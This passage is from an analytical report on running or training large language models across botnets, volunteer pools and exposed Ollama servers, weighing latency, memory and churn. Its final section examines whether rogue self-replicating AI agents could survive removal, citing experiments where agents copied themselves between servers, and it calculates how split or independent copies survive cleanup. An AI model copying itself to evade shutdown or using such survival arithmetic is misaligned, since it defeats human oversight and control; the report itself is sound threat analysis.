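| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Folding@home's published peak for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Decentralised training runs grew more slowly in 2026 than the earlier trend. The eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B took about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest decentralised runs of 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A 20-fold increase from there would have brought the largest run of 2026 to at least 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the size of Covenant-72B. A few runs can't establish a new trend, since one large project would change the growth rate, but so far they support Epoch AI's doubt that decentralised training will catch up this decade.

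Data centres have meanwhile continued to grow. According to Epoch AI's list of key figures, the largest training run with a known size is still Grok 4, from July 2025. It used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. If the fivefold annual growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

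Ownership is another obstacle. In December 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of that capacity. Epoch AI sees a large theoretical reserve in this equipment because much of it may be idle at times. But five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the total by the end of 2025, and they have little reason to lend chips to a public pool because they can build efficient data centres of their own.

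A pool of gaming cards doesn't depend on those companies. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes Salad, a Utah company that pays people for the use of their computers. Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, about a fifth as many as Folding@home had at its peak, but modern cards are much faster.

The Pluralis-8B run gives a rough idea of what Salad's cards could do. Its nodes were rated at about 290 trillion operations per second on average, and the whole pool achieved about 22% of its rated speed. At the same average speed, 60,000 cards would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Many of Salad's cards are probably slower, and the calculation assumes that a training method tested on about 100 nodes would work as well on 600 times as many.

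Companies in this market mostly sell inference with smaller open models. One startup, Far Labs, plans to split models across several home machines and claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. It had not launched its service when Tom's Hardware wrote about the company in September.

### What botnets are made of

Botnets can contain more devices than any volunteer pool. Most of the largest found in recent years consist of cheap household electronics, though one older network consisted of ordinary PCs.

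| Botnet | Main devices | Reported size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | Home PCs running Windows | 19 million | Internet addresses over about eight years |
| Raptor Train | Routers, cameras and storage devices | 260,000 | Infected devices in June 2024 |
| BadBox 2.0 | Television boxes, tablets and projectors | 10 million | Infected devices, as of July 2025 |
| Kimwolf | Television boxes | 1.8 million | Infected devices in late 2025 |

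The US Department of Justice announced in May 2024 that it had dismantled 911 S5 and arrested its administrator. The network's customers paid to route their traffic through other people's home connections. Its 19 million internet addresses represent fewer than 19 million computers, because a home's address can change many times in eight years. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2022 that the service offered hundreds of thousands of Windows computers on a given day, which is a better guide to how many machines it could use at once.

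Estimates for BadBox 2.0 also vary widely. The security company HUMAN counted more than a million infected devices in March 2025. Four months later, Google put the number at more than 10 million in a lawsuit against the network's operators. The devices run versions of Android that Google has not certified.

Routers and cameras usually have well under 1 GB of memory, and cheap television boxes typically have 1 to 4 GB, some of which the operating system needs. Almost none of these devices could hold even an 8B model at 4 bits. Their graphics chips can decode video but are far too weak to replace a gaming card.

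A pool's total memory is a misleading measure of its ability to run a large model, because the memory is split into very small pieces connected only by home internet links. If each of Kimwolf's 1.8 million devices had 2 GB, the total would be 3.6 million GB, thousands of times as much as a trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits.

Those links may also be slower than the typical home upload of 39 to 60 Mbit/s. The Chinese security laboratory XLab, which described Kimwolf in December 2025, estimated that the botnet could send nearly 30 terabits per second in an attack. Divided among 1.8 million devices, that is about 17 Mbit/s each. The speed per device could be higher, since some devices are switched off at any given time.

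Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, found that devices stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for about 17 days on average. Volunteers contributing to Pluralis-8B stayed for about three days. An infected device may not always be switched on, though routers, unlike many PCs, run all day.

### How many infected PCs have a useful graphics card

A botnet of PCs would be much more useful than one of television boxes, but there is no good count of the graphics cards in PC botnets. Surveys of other PC owners suggest an upper limit.

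In Valve's 2025 surveys of people who use its Steam games store, about a third had 8 GB of graphics memory, the most common amount, and only a few percent had 24 GB. Steam's customers buy graphics cards for games, so the share with 24 GB must be lower among all home PCs. Many home and office computers have only a basic graphics chip that borrows part of the main memory.

Folding@home's volunteers were also more likely than most people to own good hardware. Even so, the project had about 280,000 GPUs for over a million devices, or fewer than 28 per hundred, and some of the GPUs were old or weak.

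If one in ten infected PCs had a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory, a botnet with 300,000 PCs online would contain 30,000 such cards, half as many as Salad lists. One in ten is only a guess, and a share of 3% would give 9,000 cards, while 20% would give 60,000. In every case, most of the pool would be ordinary processors with 8 or 16 GB of main memory, part of which the owners would be using.

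### Mining as a precedent for stolen computing

Most of these botnets use a device's internet connection more than its processor. Illicit cryptocurrency mining is the clearest case of criminals using other people's machines for heavy computation. In January 2018, the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows machines, many of them probably servers. It had mined about 8,900 Monero, worth up to $3.6 million at the time.

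Monero suits this purpose because ordinary processors can mine it efficiently. Each machine receives a short description of the current puzzle, tries possible answers and reports back only when it finds a good one. Since a 2019 rule change, mining at full speed has required a little over 2 GB of memory per machine, which most PCs can spare.

Smominru shows that criminals can keep hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines busy and profit from them. But mining is much more like Folding@home's work units than like a split language model, because when a machine disappears, only its own guesses are lost, and no machine has to wait for another. Smominru also doesn't show that the machines had strong GPUs.

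### 175,000 exposed AI servers

Another group of scattered machines already runs language models using Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can use it, but some owners make it reachable from the internet, deliberately or by mistake. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys to count the exposed machines, or hosts.

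The researchers scanned the internet over 293 days. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, and noted which models each host had and what it could do. Most hosts were not online for long:

| Group | Hosts | Share of all observations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen only once | 36%, about 63,000 | Under 1% |
| Seen more than 100 times | 13%, about 23,000 | Nearly 76% |

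The hosts in the second group stayed online for four to five months on average, according to *The silent substrate*, a Computer Weekly article by the study's co-author Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro. A smaller set of 5,000 capable hosts was reachable 87% of the time.

Far fewer than 175,000 hosts were available at any moment. The project made about 25,000 observations a day, so if it scanned at least once a day and counted each host once per scan, a typical scan found at most about 25,000 hosts. The total may also count some home computers several times, if the researchers identified hosts by internet addresses that later changed.

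### What the exposed servers can run

Models of 8B to 14B were the most common size in the study, but only 26% of hosts had them, and models of 1B to 3B and 4B to 7B were almost as common. Of the quantization formats that the researchers saw, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. Bernadett-Shapiro nonetheless describes an 8B to 14B model at 4 bits per weight as the typical setup, and says it works on a high-end gaming card or a recent Mac.

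These figures show what the owners had installed, not what their hardware could handle. A powerful server may hold only a small model because its owner needs nothing larger. A host with an 8B model may not have a graphics card, since an ordinary laptop can run such a model on its processor alone. Even a 14B model, which takes up 7 GB at 4 bits, could run that way at up to about 7 tokens per second.

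Many of the hosts are not in homes. SentinelLABS attributed 32% to the largest cloud companies and 32% to telecom and residential networks. A different classification by network type put 56% on fixed telecom connections, which include home internet services. The researchers could not classify 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method.

The balance changes if we count only the hosts that were running a model at the time of the scan. Smaller independent cloud providers had the largest share of these, 32.8%, according to Computer Weekly. Home machines tended to have more models installed but ran them less often. The most dependable machines in this pool are therefore more likely to be rented servers than home PCs, and cloud companies can switch off the servers they rent out.

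No single person controls these hosts, so they are not a botnet. Each runs whole models and exchanges no layers or updates with the others. But SentinelLABS warns that outsiders can send work to unprotected hosts while the owners pay for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts offered models that can do more than write text if the owner has connected software tools for them to call.

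## Whether a large model could run or train on a botnet-like pool

The projects described so far show that scattered machines can share a large model, but most of those machines were much stronger than most PCs in a botnet would be, and their owners kept them online on purpose.

### What each project needed

| Project | What the nodes divided | Least hardware per node | Links | Nodes at once | Stable central parts | Result |
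|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, test on two continents | Layers | Gaming card with 11 GB | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 14 | None, but the user's own machine had to stay on | 176B model at 0.83 tokens per second |
| exo, four Macs | Every layer | Mac Studio (1,500 GB of memory in all) | Direct cables, delay under 50 microseconds | 4 | Everything, since one person ran it | Trillion-parameter model at 28.3 tokens per second |
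| INTELLECT-1 | Training text | Eight H100s, 640 GB | 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s | Up to 14 | Admission and saved copies | 10B model about as good as LLaMA 7B |
| INTELLECT-2 | Attempts at problems | About 64 GB of GPU memory | 590 Mbit/s average download | Not reported | Training cluster, relays, validators | Slight improvement to a 32B model |
| Covenant-72B | Training text | Eight B200s | Reported as 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | Up to 20 merged | Lead validator and cloud storage | 72B model about as good as K2 |
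| Pluralis-8B | Layers and training text | 24 GB graphics card, 80 GB of main memory | 200 Mbit/s, delay up to 80 ms | About 60, plus 44 run by Pluralis | First and last stages, averaging, admission | 8.6B model, close to a dedicated cluster over the first 45% of training |

None of these projects relied on PCs without a strong graphics chip, and all of them needed at least one machine that stayed on, even if it was only the user's own. The runs that coped best when nodes left had spare ones. Pluralis kept more nodes in its middle stages than it needed, and Lidin and colleagues set the rewards for Covenant-72B so that slightly more participants were always active than each merge could use.

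The runs differed mainly in how much of the model each node had to hold. Each node held a few layers in Petals and Pluralis-8B, a slice of every layer in exo, and a full copy in the other runs.

A large pool of good hardware doesn't guarantee a good model either. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40B model that approved contributors were training over the internet. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which random guessing would give about 25%.

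### A trillion parameters on ordinary PCs

Suppose a pool of PCs had to run a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. The weights take up 500 GB. If every PC has 4 GB of memory to spare, the model needs 125 of them. With 50 milliseconds for each hop from one PC to the next, a token takes

125 × 50 ms = 6.25 seconds

A 500-token reply would take 52 minutes. A long task in which the model writes a million tokens, one after another, would take 72 days. More free memory shortens the chain:

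| Free memory per PC | PCs in the chain | Network delay per token | Highest speed, tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 125 | 6.25 s | 0.16 | 72 days |
| 20 GB | 25 | 1.25 s | 0.8 | 14 days |
| 60 GB | 9 | 0.45 s | 2.2 | 5 days |

These are best cases because they leave out the time spent computing. An ordinary processor reads about 50 GB of weights per second from main memory. If the model uses all its weights for every token, this adds 10 seconds per token in total, no matter how many PCs share the work. With a mixture-of-experts model that used about one in 18 of its weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the PCs would read 28 GB and add only 0.55 seconds.

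The calculation also assumes that the model can be split into 4 GB pieces. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but only 61 layers, so an average layer is 8 GB and wouldn't fit on one of these PCs. The pool would have to spread each layer's experts across several machines. Sending a token to its experts and back takes two hops per layer, or 122 in all, so the total delay would be about the same. PCs with 20 GB free could each hold two whole layers, so the chain would have 31 PCs instead of 25 and generate at most 0.65 tokens per second.

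Long prompts are a separate problem, because they depend on bandwidth. If the model passes on 8,192 numbers per token, as Llama 2 70B does, a prompt of 100,000 tokens sends this much over every link:

100,000 × 8,192 × 16 bits ≈ 13 Gbit, or 1.6 GB

At 60 Mbit/s, that takes nearly four minutes, and average upload speeds are lower. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites averages of 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China in April 2026.

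The sender can cut the prompt into pieces of 1,000 tokens so that different PCs work on different pieces at the same time. The last piece then leaves the chain after about eight minutes. With a model that uses all its weights, computing would take longer than sending. Each PC performs about a trillion operations per second and would need 27 minutes for its share, so the whole prompt would take about an hour.

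The KV cache also takes up memory. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that a model the size of GPT-3 needs 9.6 GB of cache for a text of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would need about 470 GB, almost as much as the trillion-parameter model's weights, and the pool would need nearly twice as many PCs. Newer models have much smaller caches. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 13 GB for 100,000 tokens.

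### Keeping every stage online

A chain of 125 PCs stops if one of them is off, unless another PC has the same part of the model. Suppose each PC is on for a fraction *u* of the time, and *c* PCs hold each of the *s* stages. If the PCs switch off independently of each other, the chance that every stage has at least one PC online is

(1 − (1 − *u*)^*c*)^*s*

If a model is split into 125 stages and each PC is on 70% of the time, the whole model is available only 3% of the time with three copies of each stage. It is available 74% of the time with five copies and 99% of the time with eight, which take 1,000 PCs.

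The number of PCs the pool needs depends strongly on how often they are on. The next table shows how many are needed to keep the whole model available at least 99% of the time.

| Share of time each PC is on | 125 stages: copies of each | Total PCs | 25 stages: copies of each | Total PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 625 | 4 | 100 |
| 70% | 8 | 1,000 | 7 | 175 |
| 50% | 14 | 1,750 | 12 | 300 |
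| 33% (eight hours a day) | 24 | 3,000 | 20 | 500 |

Even 3,000 PCs is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of Windows computers that 911 S5 offered on a given day, so a large botnet would have enough machines to keep all the pieces available if the machines failed independently.

The PCs in a pool wouldn't go offline independently, because people in the same region switch off their computers at about the same time. If a pool has eight copies of each of the model's 125 stages and the share of PCs online falls from 70% to 40% at night, the chance that at least one copy of every stage is online falls from 99% to 12%. Spreading the copies over several time zones would help, but data would then have to travel farther between stages.

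Each reply also depends on the particular PCs that hold its KV cache, so having a copy of every stage online isn't enough to finish it. If a PC stays on for eight hours at a time on average, one of the 125 in use drops out about every four minutes, and the chain generates fewer than 40 tokens in that time.

Petals can continue a reply after such a failure by sending the saved inputs to a replacement. For short texts this takes seconds. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the inputs take up 0.8 GB even at 8 bits per number, and sending them at 60 Mbit/s takes nearly two minutes. The replacement PC then has to process them, which takes at least another minute and a half for the mixture-of-experts model. The chain would spend much of its time on repairs. With a model that uses all its weights, each repair would take about 27 minutes, and another PC would drop out long before the repair was finished.

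A chain of 25 PCs would lose one only every 19 minutes. Memory per machine therefore affects reliability as well as speed.

### Using machines that are close together

The 50-millisecond hop is reasonable for a pool spread over a continent or more. If all the PCs were close enough for 10-millisecond hops, 125 of them would need 1.25 seconds per token and 25 would need 0.25 seconds.

Machines that are close on a map can still have slow connections to each other. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split a 7B model between a local graphics card and rented GPUs in Texas. A round trip took 80 to 100 milliseconds with one provider. It took 200 to 400 milliseconds with another, whose GPUs were also in Texas, because that provider sent all connections through servers in Virginia. Home PCs behind routers sometimes need relays,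 as Mesh LLM's do, and the detour adds delay in the same way.

Cunningham estimates that the split model would write 15 to 19 tokens per second if the round trip took 20 milliseconds, up from about 9 at 80 milliseconds. But each token requires only one round trip in this system, compared with 25 hops in a chain of 25 PCs.

Software also adds delay. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM at 2.46 tokens per second on three A100s in a single server, and at 1.71 on three separate servers with a fast network and a round trip of under 5 milliseconds. Splitting the model this way added about 60 milliseconds per server to each token, which is more than the hop in the estimate above, and the network accounts for little of it. Some of this delay is avoidable. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*,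 measured only 3 milliseconds for moving data between the graphics card, the processor and the network hardware.

A nearby pool would also have fewer machines to choose from, and more of them would switch off at the same time.

### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips through the chain. A small draft model, which can run on the user's machine, predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. With the standard acceptance rule, the text is as good as if the large model had generated every token separately.

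Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a simple formula for the saving. Let *N* be the number of nodes, *t₀* the computing time per token and *t₁* the delay of each link. Writing *k* tokens one at a time takes

*k* × (*t₀* + (*N* − 1) × *t₁*)

If the model accepts *k* tokens in one pass, the time is

*k* × *t₀* + (*N* − 1) × *t₁*

The network delay per token falls by a factor of *k*. In most tests, the draft model guessed eight tokens at a time and the large model accepted three to four of them on average. The method made 8B-parameter models up to 2.6 times as fast.

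Those tests are weak evidence for a home pool. Song and colleagues used four to eight data-centre GPUs with 100 Gbit/s links, so there was little network delay to reduce. Some of the speed came from applying a looser acceptance rule to less important tokens. In one programming test, the loosest setting lowered the share of correct answers from 85% to 80% and was barely faster than a stricter one.

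Every guessed token adds a row of numbers to every message, which becomes a burden on slow links. Chen and colleagues measured this with BloomBee, their extension of Petals. They ran a 30B model on three gaming cards, with 32 requests at once and limited link speeds. A small classifier removed unlikely guesses after the first stage, which cut the data by 60%.

| Link speed | Without guessing, tokens per second | With guessing | Change |
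|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Gbit/s | 104 | 117 | +12.5% |
| 500 Mbit/s | 102 | 103 | +1% |
| 250 Mbit/s | 95 | 75 | −21% |

This looks like bad news for home connections, but the result depends on the number of requests. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which guessing starts to pay off. Leaving out computing time, it is

*b* × (*g* − *a*) × *D* ÷ ((*a* − 1) × *t*)

Here *b* is the number of simultaneous requests, *g* the number of guesses per request, *a* the average number of tokens gained per pass, *D* the size of one token's row and *t* the delay per hop. With eight guesses, four tokens gained, 8,192 numbers per row and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the threshold is 3.5 Mbit/s for a single request. For 32 requests it is 112 Mbit/s, almost twice a typical home upload speed.

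Guessing should therefore help a single long task on a home pool. Sending eight rows instead of one takes about 17 milliseconds per hop at 60 Mbit/s, so a pass through 125 PCs would take 8.4 seconds. At four tokens per pass, each token would take 2.1 seconds, and a million tokens would take 24 days instead of 72. Nobody has measured this on a chain nearly that long.

A good draft model matters. Cunningham tried a method that works without one, taking its guesses from word sequences that come up during the calculation. It yielded only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per pass on average, though up to seven for some code. On one link, this raised the speed from about 8 tokens per second to between 8 and 9.

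### Many requests at once

Like Petals, the chain could serve many requests at once, which helps even on very slow links. At 20 Mbit/s, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 2 tokens per second each. This was 1.76 times as fast as Petals, because BloomBee compressed messages losslessly and sent part of each batch while the cards worked on the rest.

Chen and colleagues imitated these links by limiting bandwidth inside a data centre, so their test probably left out much of the delay between real homes. They also ran the model on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, with links of 280 to 643 Mbit/s. It reached 108 tokens per second for the whole batch, compared with 89 for Petals.

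At 60 Mbit/s, each link in the chain of 125 PCs could carry about 450 tokens per second, far more than one reply could use. The PCs would run out of memory for KV caches well before the links reached that limit. The pool could raise its output only by running independent tasks at the same time. If it ran 100 tasks of a million tokens each, every task would still take at least 72 days.

### Sparse models and larger memories

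Mixture-of-experts models solve the computing problem but do not reduce the network delay, since each token must still pass through every layer. Measurements of such models on slow links are scarce. Chen and colleagues tested Mixtral-8×7B over four stages and found that communication took up most of the time, as it does with ordinary models. Overlapping computing with sending raised throughput by 11% at 20 Mbit/s but slowed the model by nearly a fifth on a fast network.

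A sparse model also makes it easier to avoid the network. In the experiments that Willison described, single computers read only the experts they needed from a solid-state drive. If the drive reads 8 GB per second, fetching the 28 GB needed for each token takes 3.5 seconds. In the best case, one PC with a fast drive and 500 GB of free storage could therefore run the trillion-parameter model almost twice as fast as a chain of 125 PCs, and it wouldn't have to wait for other machines.

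Larger main memories have a similar effect. BloomBee can move the KV cache from the graphics cards to main memory, which let it run the 30B model on two cards instead of three. Although main memory is slower, throughput over 20 Mbit/s connections rose by 22% because the chain had one fewer hop.

The machines with the most memory might be able to run the whole model alone, without a chain. The contributors to Pluralis-8B had a median of 504 GB of main memory, just enough for the trillion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits. A machine with that much memory could generate up to 1.8 tokens per second if it read the weights at 50 GB per second. Home PCs with that much memory are very rare, so a pool of such machines would consist mostly of servers and workstations.

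The improvements can be combined, but their benefits don't simply multiply. With 25 PCs that each have 20 GB free, 10-millisecond hops, and a draft model that gains four tokens per pass, the network would allow almost 6 tokens per second. However, the draft model's eight guesses may need different experts, so the PCs might have to read up to eight times as many weights in each pass. On ordinary processors, the speed would be between 0.8 and 3 tokens per second, depending on how much the experts overlap, compared with about 1.2 without guessing.

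That is slow but usable, and a million tokens would take 4 to 15 days. It requires PCs that have 20 GB to spare, are close together and are rarely switched off. Those are much better conditions than a typical botnet would offer.

### One small model per machine

The pool could instead run a complete small model on each machine. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB, plus about 1 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, so it fits on many PCs with 8 GB of memory if their owners aren't using most of it. An ordinary processor can run it at up to 12 tokens per second. In the time the chain of 125 PCs takes to generate one token with a trillion-parameter model, a single PC could generate about 75 tokens with the small model.

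| | One trillion-parameter model on 125 PCs | An 8B model on each PC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed of one reply | 0.16 tokens per second | 12 tokens per second |
| Time for a million tokens | 72 days | 23 hours |
| If one PC switches off | The reply stops until another PC takes over | Only that PC's work stops |
| Traffic between PCs | A message for every token and stage | None |

Small models can be quite capable. Song and colleagues found that the 2025 model Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 92% of the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K. The chat version of Covenant-72B, which has nine times as many parameters, scored 64% on GSM8K. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large.

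A PC with a 24 GB graphics card can hold a larger model. QwQ-32B, the starting point for INTELLECT-2, takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per weight. It scored 77% on AIME 2024 at full precision, and quantization would probably lower that score somewhat.

These tests consist of short problems with clear answers, and both models date from 2025. The results are weak evidence of whether a small model can carry out a task with hundreds of steps, where an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the agents that copied themselves between servers used a 122B model, which would need about 61 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

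A thousand small models can search a thousand documents, or try a thousand solutions to a problem if a program can check them. But if none of them can solve a problem, running more of them won't necessarily help. A large model split across devices would be the better choice only for work that a small model can't do and that can wait for weeks.

### Training on the same pool

Training is much harder for such a pool. The next table compares each method's requirements with a PC that has 4 to 20 GB of free memory, 100 Mbit/s download and 60 Mbit/s upload speeds, and whose owner switches it off every day.

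| Method and model size | Memory | Bandwidth | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, as in INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Fails: at least 160 GB per node | Slow: 41 minutes per merge | Fails: the run paused whenever a node joined |
| SparseLoCo, as in Covenant-72B | Fails: about 1,160 GB per node | Slow: 50 minutes of downloads per merge | Tolerable, if a node can finish a round |
| Compressed pipeline, as in Pluralis-8B | Fails at 4 GB, very tight at 20 GB | Just enough | Poor: nearly seven hours before a new node counts |
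| Inference for a central trainer, as in INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Fails: 64 GB per node at 16 bits | Slow: 83 minutes per download of the weights | Works |
| DiLoCo with a 1B model | Fits in 16 to 20 GB | Works | Works if PCs stay on for several hours |

Memory rules out most of these methods before bandwidth does. At 16 bytes per parameter, a PC with 4 GB free can train a model of at most 250 million parameters, and one with 20 GB free at most 1.25 billion. Gossip averaging, which Koneputugodage and colleagues propose, would not raise these limits, because every node would still need a full copy of the model.

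Most successes with slow links involved nodes that were small clusters. Lidin and colleagues report that 15 nodes training an 8B model with SparseLoCo spent only about 12 seconds of every five minutes communicating, but each node had eight H200 GPUs.

The same caution applies to the optimistic conclusion of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The paper estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much over 100 Mbit/s links as in one place, and concludes that this is not a substantial barrier. The nodes it considers have just under the computing power of 16 H100s. One example node has 50 A100s with 4,000 GB of memory in total, and would cost $350,000 at the listed price of $7,000 per A100.

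Only the method behind Pluralis-8B splits the training state finely enough for much weaker machines. The training state of this 8.6B model takes about 138 GB, not counting working memory, so PCs with 4 GB free would have to split it into at least 35 stages. In a pool of 300,000 PCs, each stage would have more than 8,000 copies. The Pluralis run had about 16 copies per stage, and Avraham and colleagues avoided adding more to the last stage in case the copies drifted apart.

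Ordinary processors would have enough computing power to train a small model but not a large one. If each PC performed a trillion operations per second without any losses, 1,000 PCs would take almost a year to match the computation in the Pluralis-8B run, and 300,000 would take little more than a day. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the 300,000 PCs almost 13 years.

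The kind of reinforcement learning used for INTELLECT-2 suits a scattered pool better because the PCs only have to generate attempts at the training tasks. An 8B model at 4 bits would fit on many of them. But updating the weights of a model that size would still require a dependable cluster with at least 128 GB of memory.

A pool wouldn't have to train a model to run one, since anyone can download capable models. It could also adapt them. Borzunov and colleagues found light fine-tuning easier than inference on unreliable machines. In fine-tuning, the chain processes whole passages at once, so 100,000 tokens of training text, sent as one batch, need only about 125 hops in each direction, while writing 100,000 tokens takes 12.5 million hops. If a PC fails, the others can repeat the last pass, and only the user's machine has to stay on throughout.

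## Whether spreading a model out makes it harder to remove

A model that runs slowly on a botnet could still be a lasting problem if nobody could remove it. In May 2024, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, started a long argument about this. The post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, discusses AI agents that copy themselves to new computers, pay for their own computing and adapt when people try to stop them. Its author thought such an agent would be "unkillable". Several readers disagreed, and researchers at the policy institute RAND and elsewhere have since studied how governments could respond.

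### Why a large model might be easier to remove than malware

Most malware is small enough to run almost anywhere. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) notes that WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, were each only a few hundred kilobytes. The model that Air and colleagues used was hundreds of thousands of times larger. Few machines can run a model of that size, so defenders have fewer places to search.

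A working model also keeps its machine busy, which the owner may notice. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that rogue agents would constantly have to fight off attempts to detect them and shut them down. Another argued that the more work such agents did, the easier they would be to find, and that it would be fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing. Rohlf (2024) complains more broadly in *AI Replication* that warnings about self-replicating AI rarely consider its economics or the limits that constrained earlier autonomous programs.

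Governments could also restrict the supply of hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett recommends limits on selling these chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied how well rogue agents could resist removal from an AI company's own systems. According to Futurism, it concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment running if the company were determined to shut it down, but warned that this could change quickly. A company has far more control over its own computers than a government has over millions of private ones.

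### Why removing every copy might be impossible

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still expects governments to struggle once a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run it, so governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing fast.

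Some participants in the LessWrong discussion made a similar point about GPUs that nobody tracks. One had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check. But a leading defender of this view claimed only that it might be hard today to shut down every rogue agent of roughly human ability, and expected governments to be able to keep such agents away from most GPUs. So the two sides partly agree that people could limit the number of copies, and disagree mainly about whether anyone could eliminate the last ones.

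*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once self-copying agents are running on many organisations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

Other warnings add less evidence. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports a warning from Palisade Research that soon nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI. Palisade is the group behind the experiment by Air and colleagues, which tested copying, not removal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes a "point of no return", but supports the argument with an earlier article by Segerie and Gedeon, not a test.

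Dubber and Lazar doubt that a model's size would reveal it. They point out that network monitoring is patchy and that thefts of hundreds of gigabytes have gone unnoticed for a time. This is good evidence that defenders might miss the model being copied, but weaker evidence that they might miss it running, because a running model keeps using the machine after the transfer ends.

### How large a dangerous model has to be

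The hardware argument is much weaker if a small model can do serious harm. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $14 billion, and neither program contained any AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a possible "swarm" of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and home devices, though nobody has observed one. The agents would be hard to eradicate because they would be numerous and able to copy themselves.

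A reader of the LessWrong post objected that people will deliberately give sensitive work to millions of other AI models, which are more worrying than a few agents struggling to survive. The author answered that an agent whose only goal was to copy itself would only have to pay its own costs, not keep up with the best models. That is a reason to expect such an agent to last, but not to expect it to be dangerous.

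Models are also shrinking. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These figures allow a rough, indirect estimate of how much memory a future model will need. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, computation grows with the square of the size. An 8B model is 125 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, so training it takes about 15,600 times less computation. An 8B model would therefore match today's trillion-parameter models in about nine years at a threefold improvement per year, or in less than two and a half years at a 60-fold improvement.

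The date could come sooner, because developers often train small models on extra text. The wide range still matters, because most home PCs could soon run a copy of today's best models at the fast end but won't be able to for years at the slow end.

### Split models and independent copies

Defenders can stop a split model by removing every copy of just one stage, whereas stopping a pool of complete small models requires finding every model in it.

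Suppose that *c* machines hold each of *s* stages, and defenders clean a fraction *r* of all the machines, chosen at random. The chance that at least one copy of every stage survives is

(1 − *r*^*c*)^*s*

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model split into 125 stages and compares it with a pool in which each PC has its own 8B model.

| PCs in the pool | Copies of each stage | Share cleaned | Chance that the split model survives | Small models left |
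|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 50% | 61% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 70% | Under 0.1% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 2,400 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 2,400 | 99.9% | Under 0.01% | 300 |

Spreading a model out therefore makes it harder to remove only if the pool is much larger than the model needs. In the smaller pool, a cleanup that left 300 of the small models running would probably still stop the split model.

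Defenders could do much better than chance if they knew which machines held which stage. In the pool of 1,000, cleaning the right eight PCs would stop the model. Defenders who could read a directory like the one in Petals would know which PCs to clean first. With independent small models, cleaning one PC does not affect the others.

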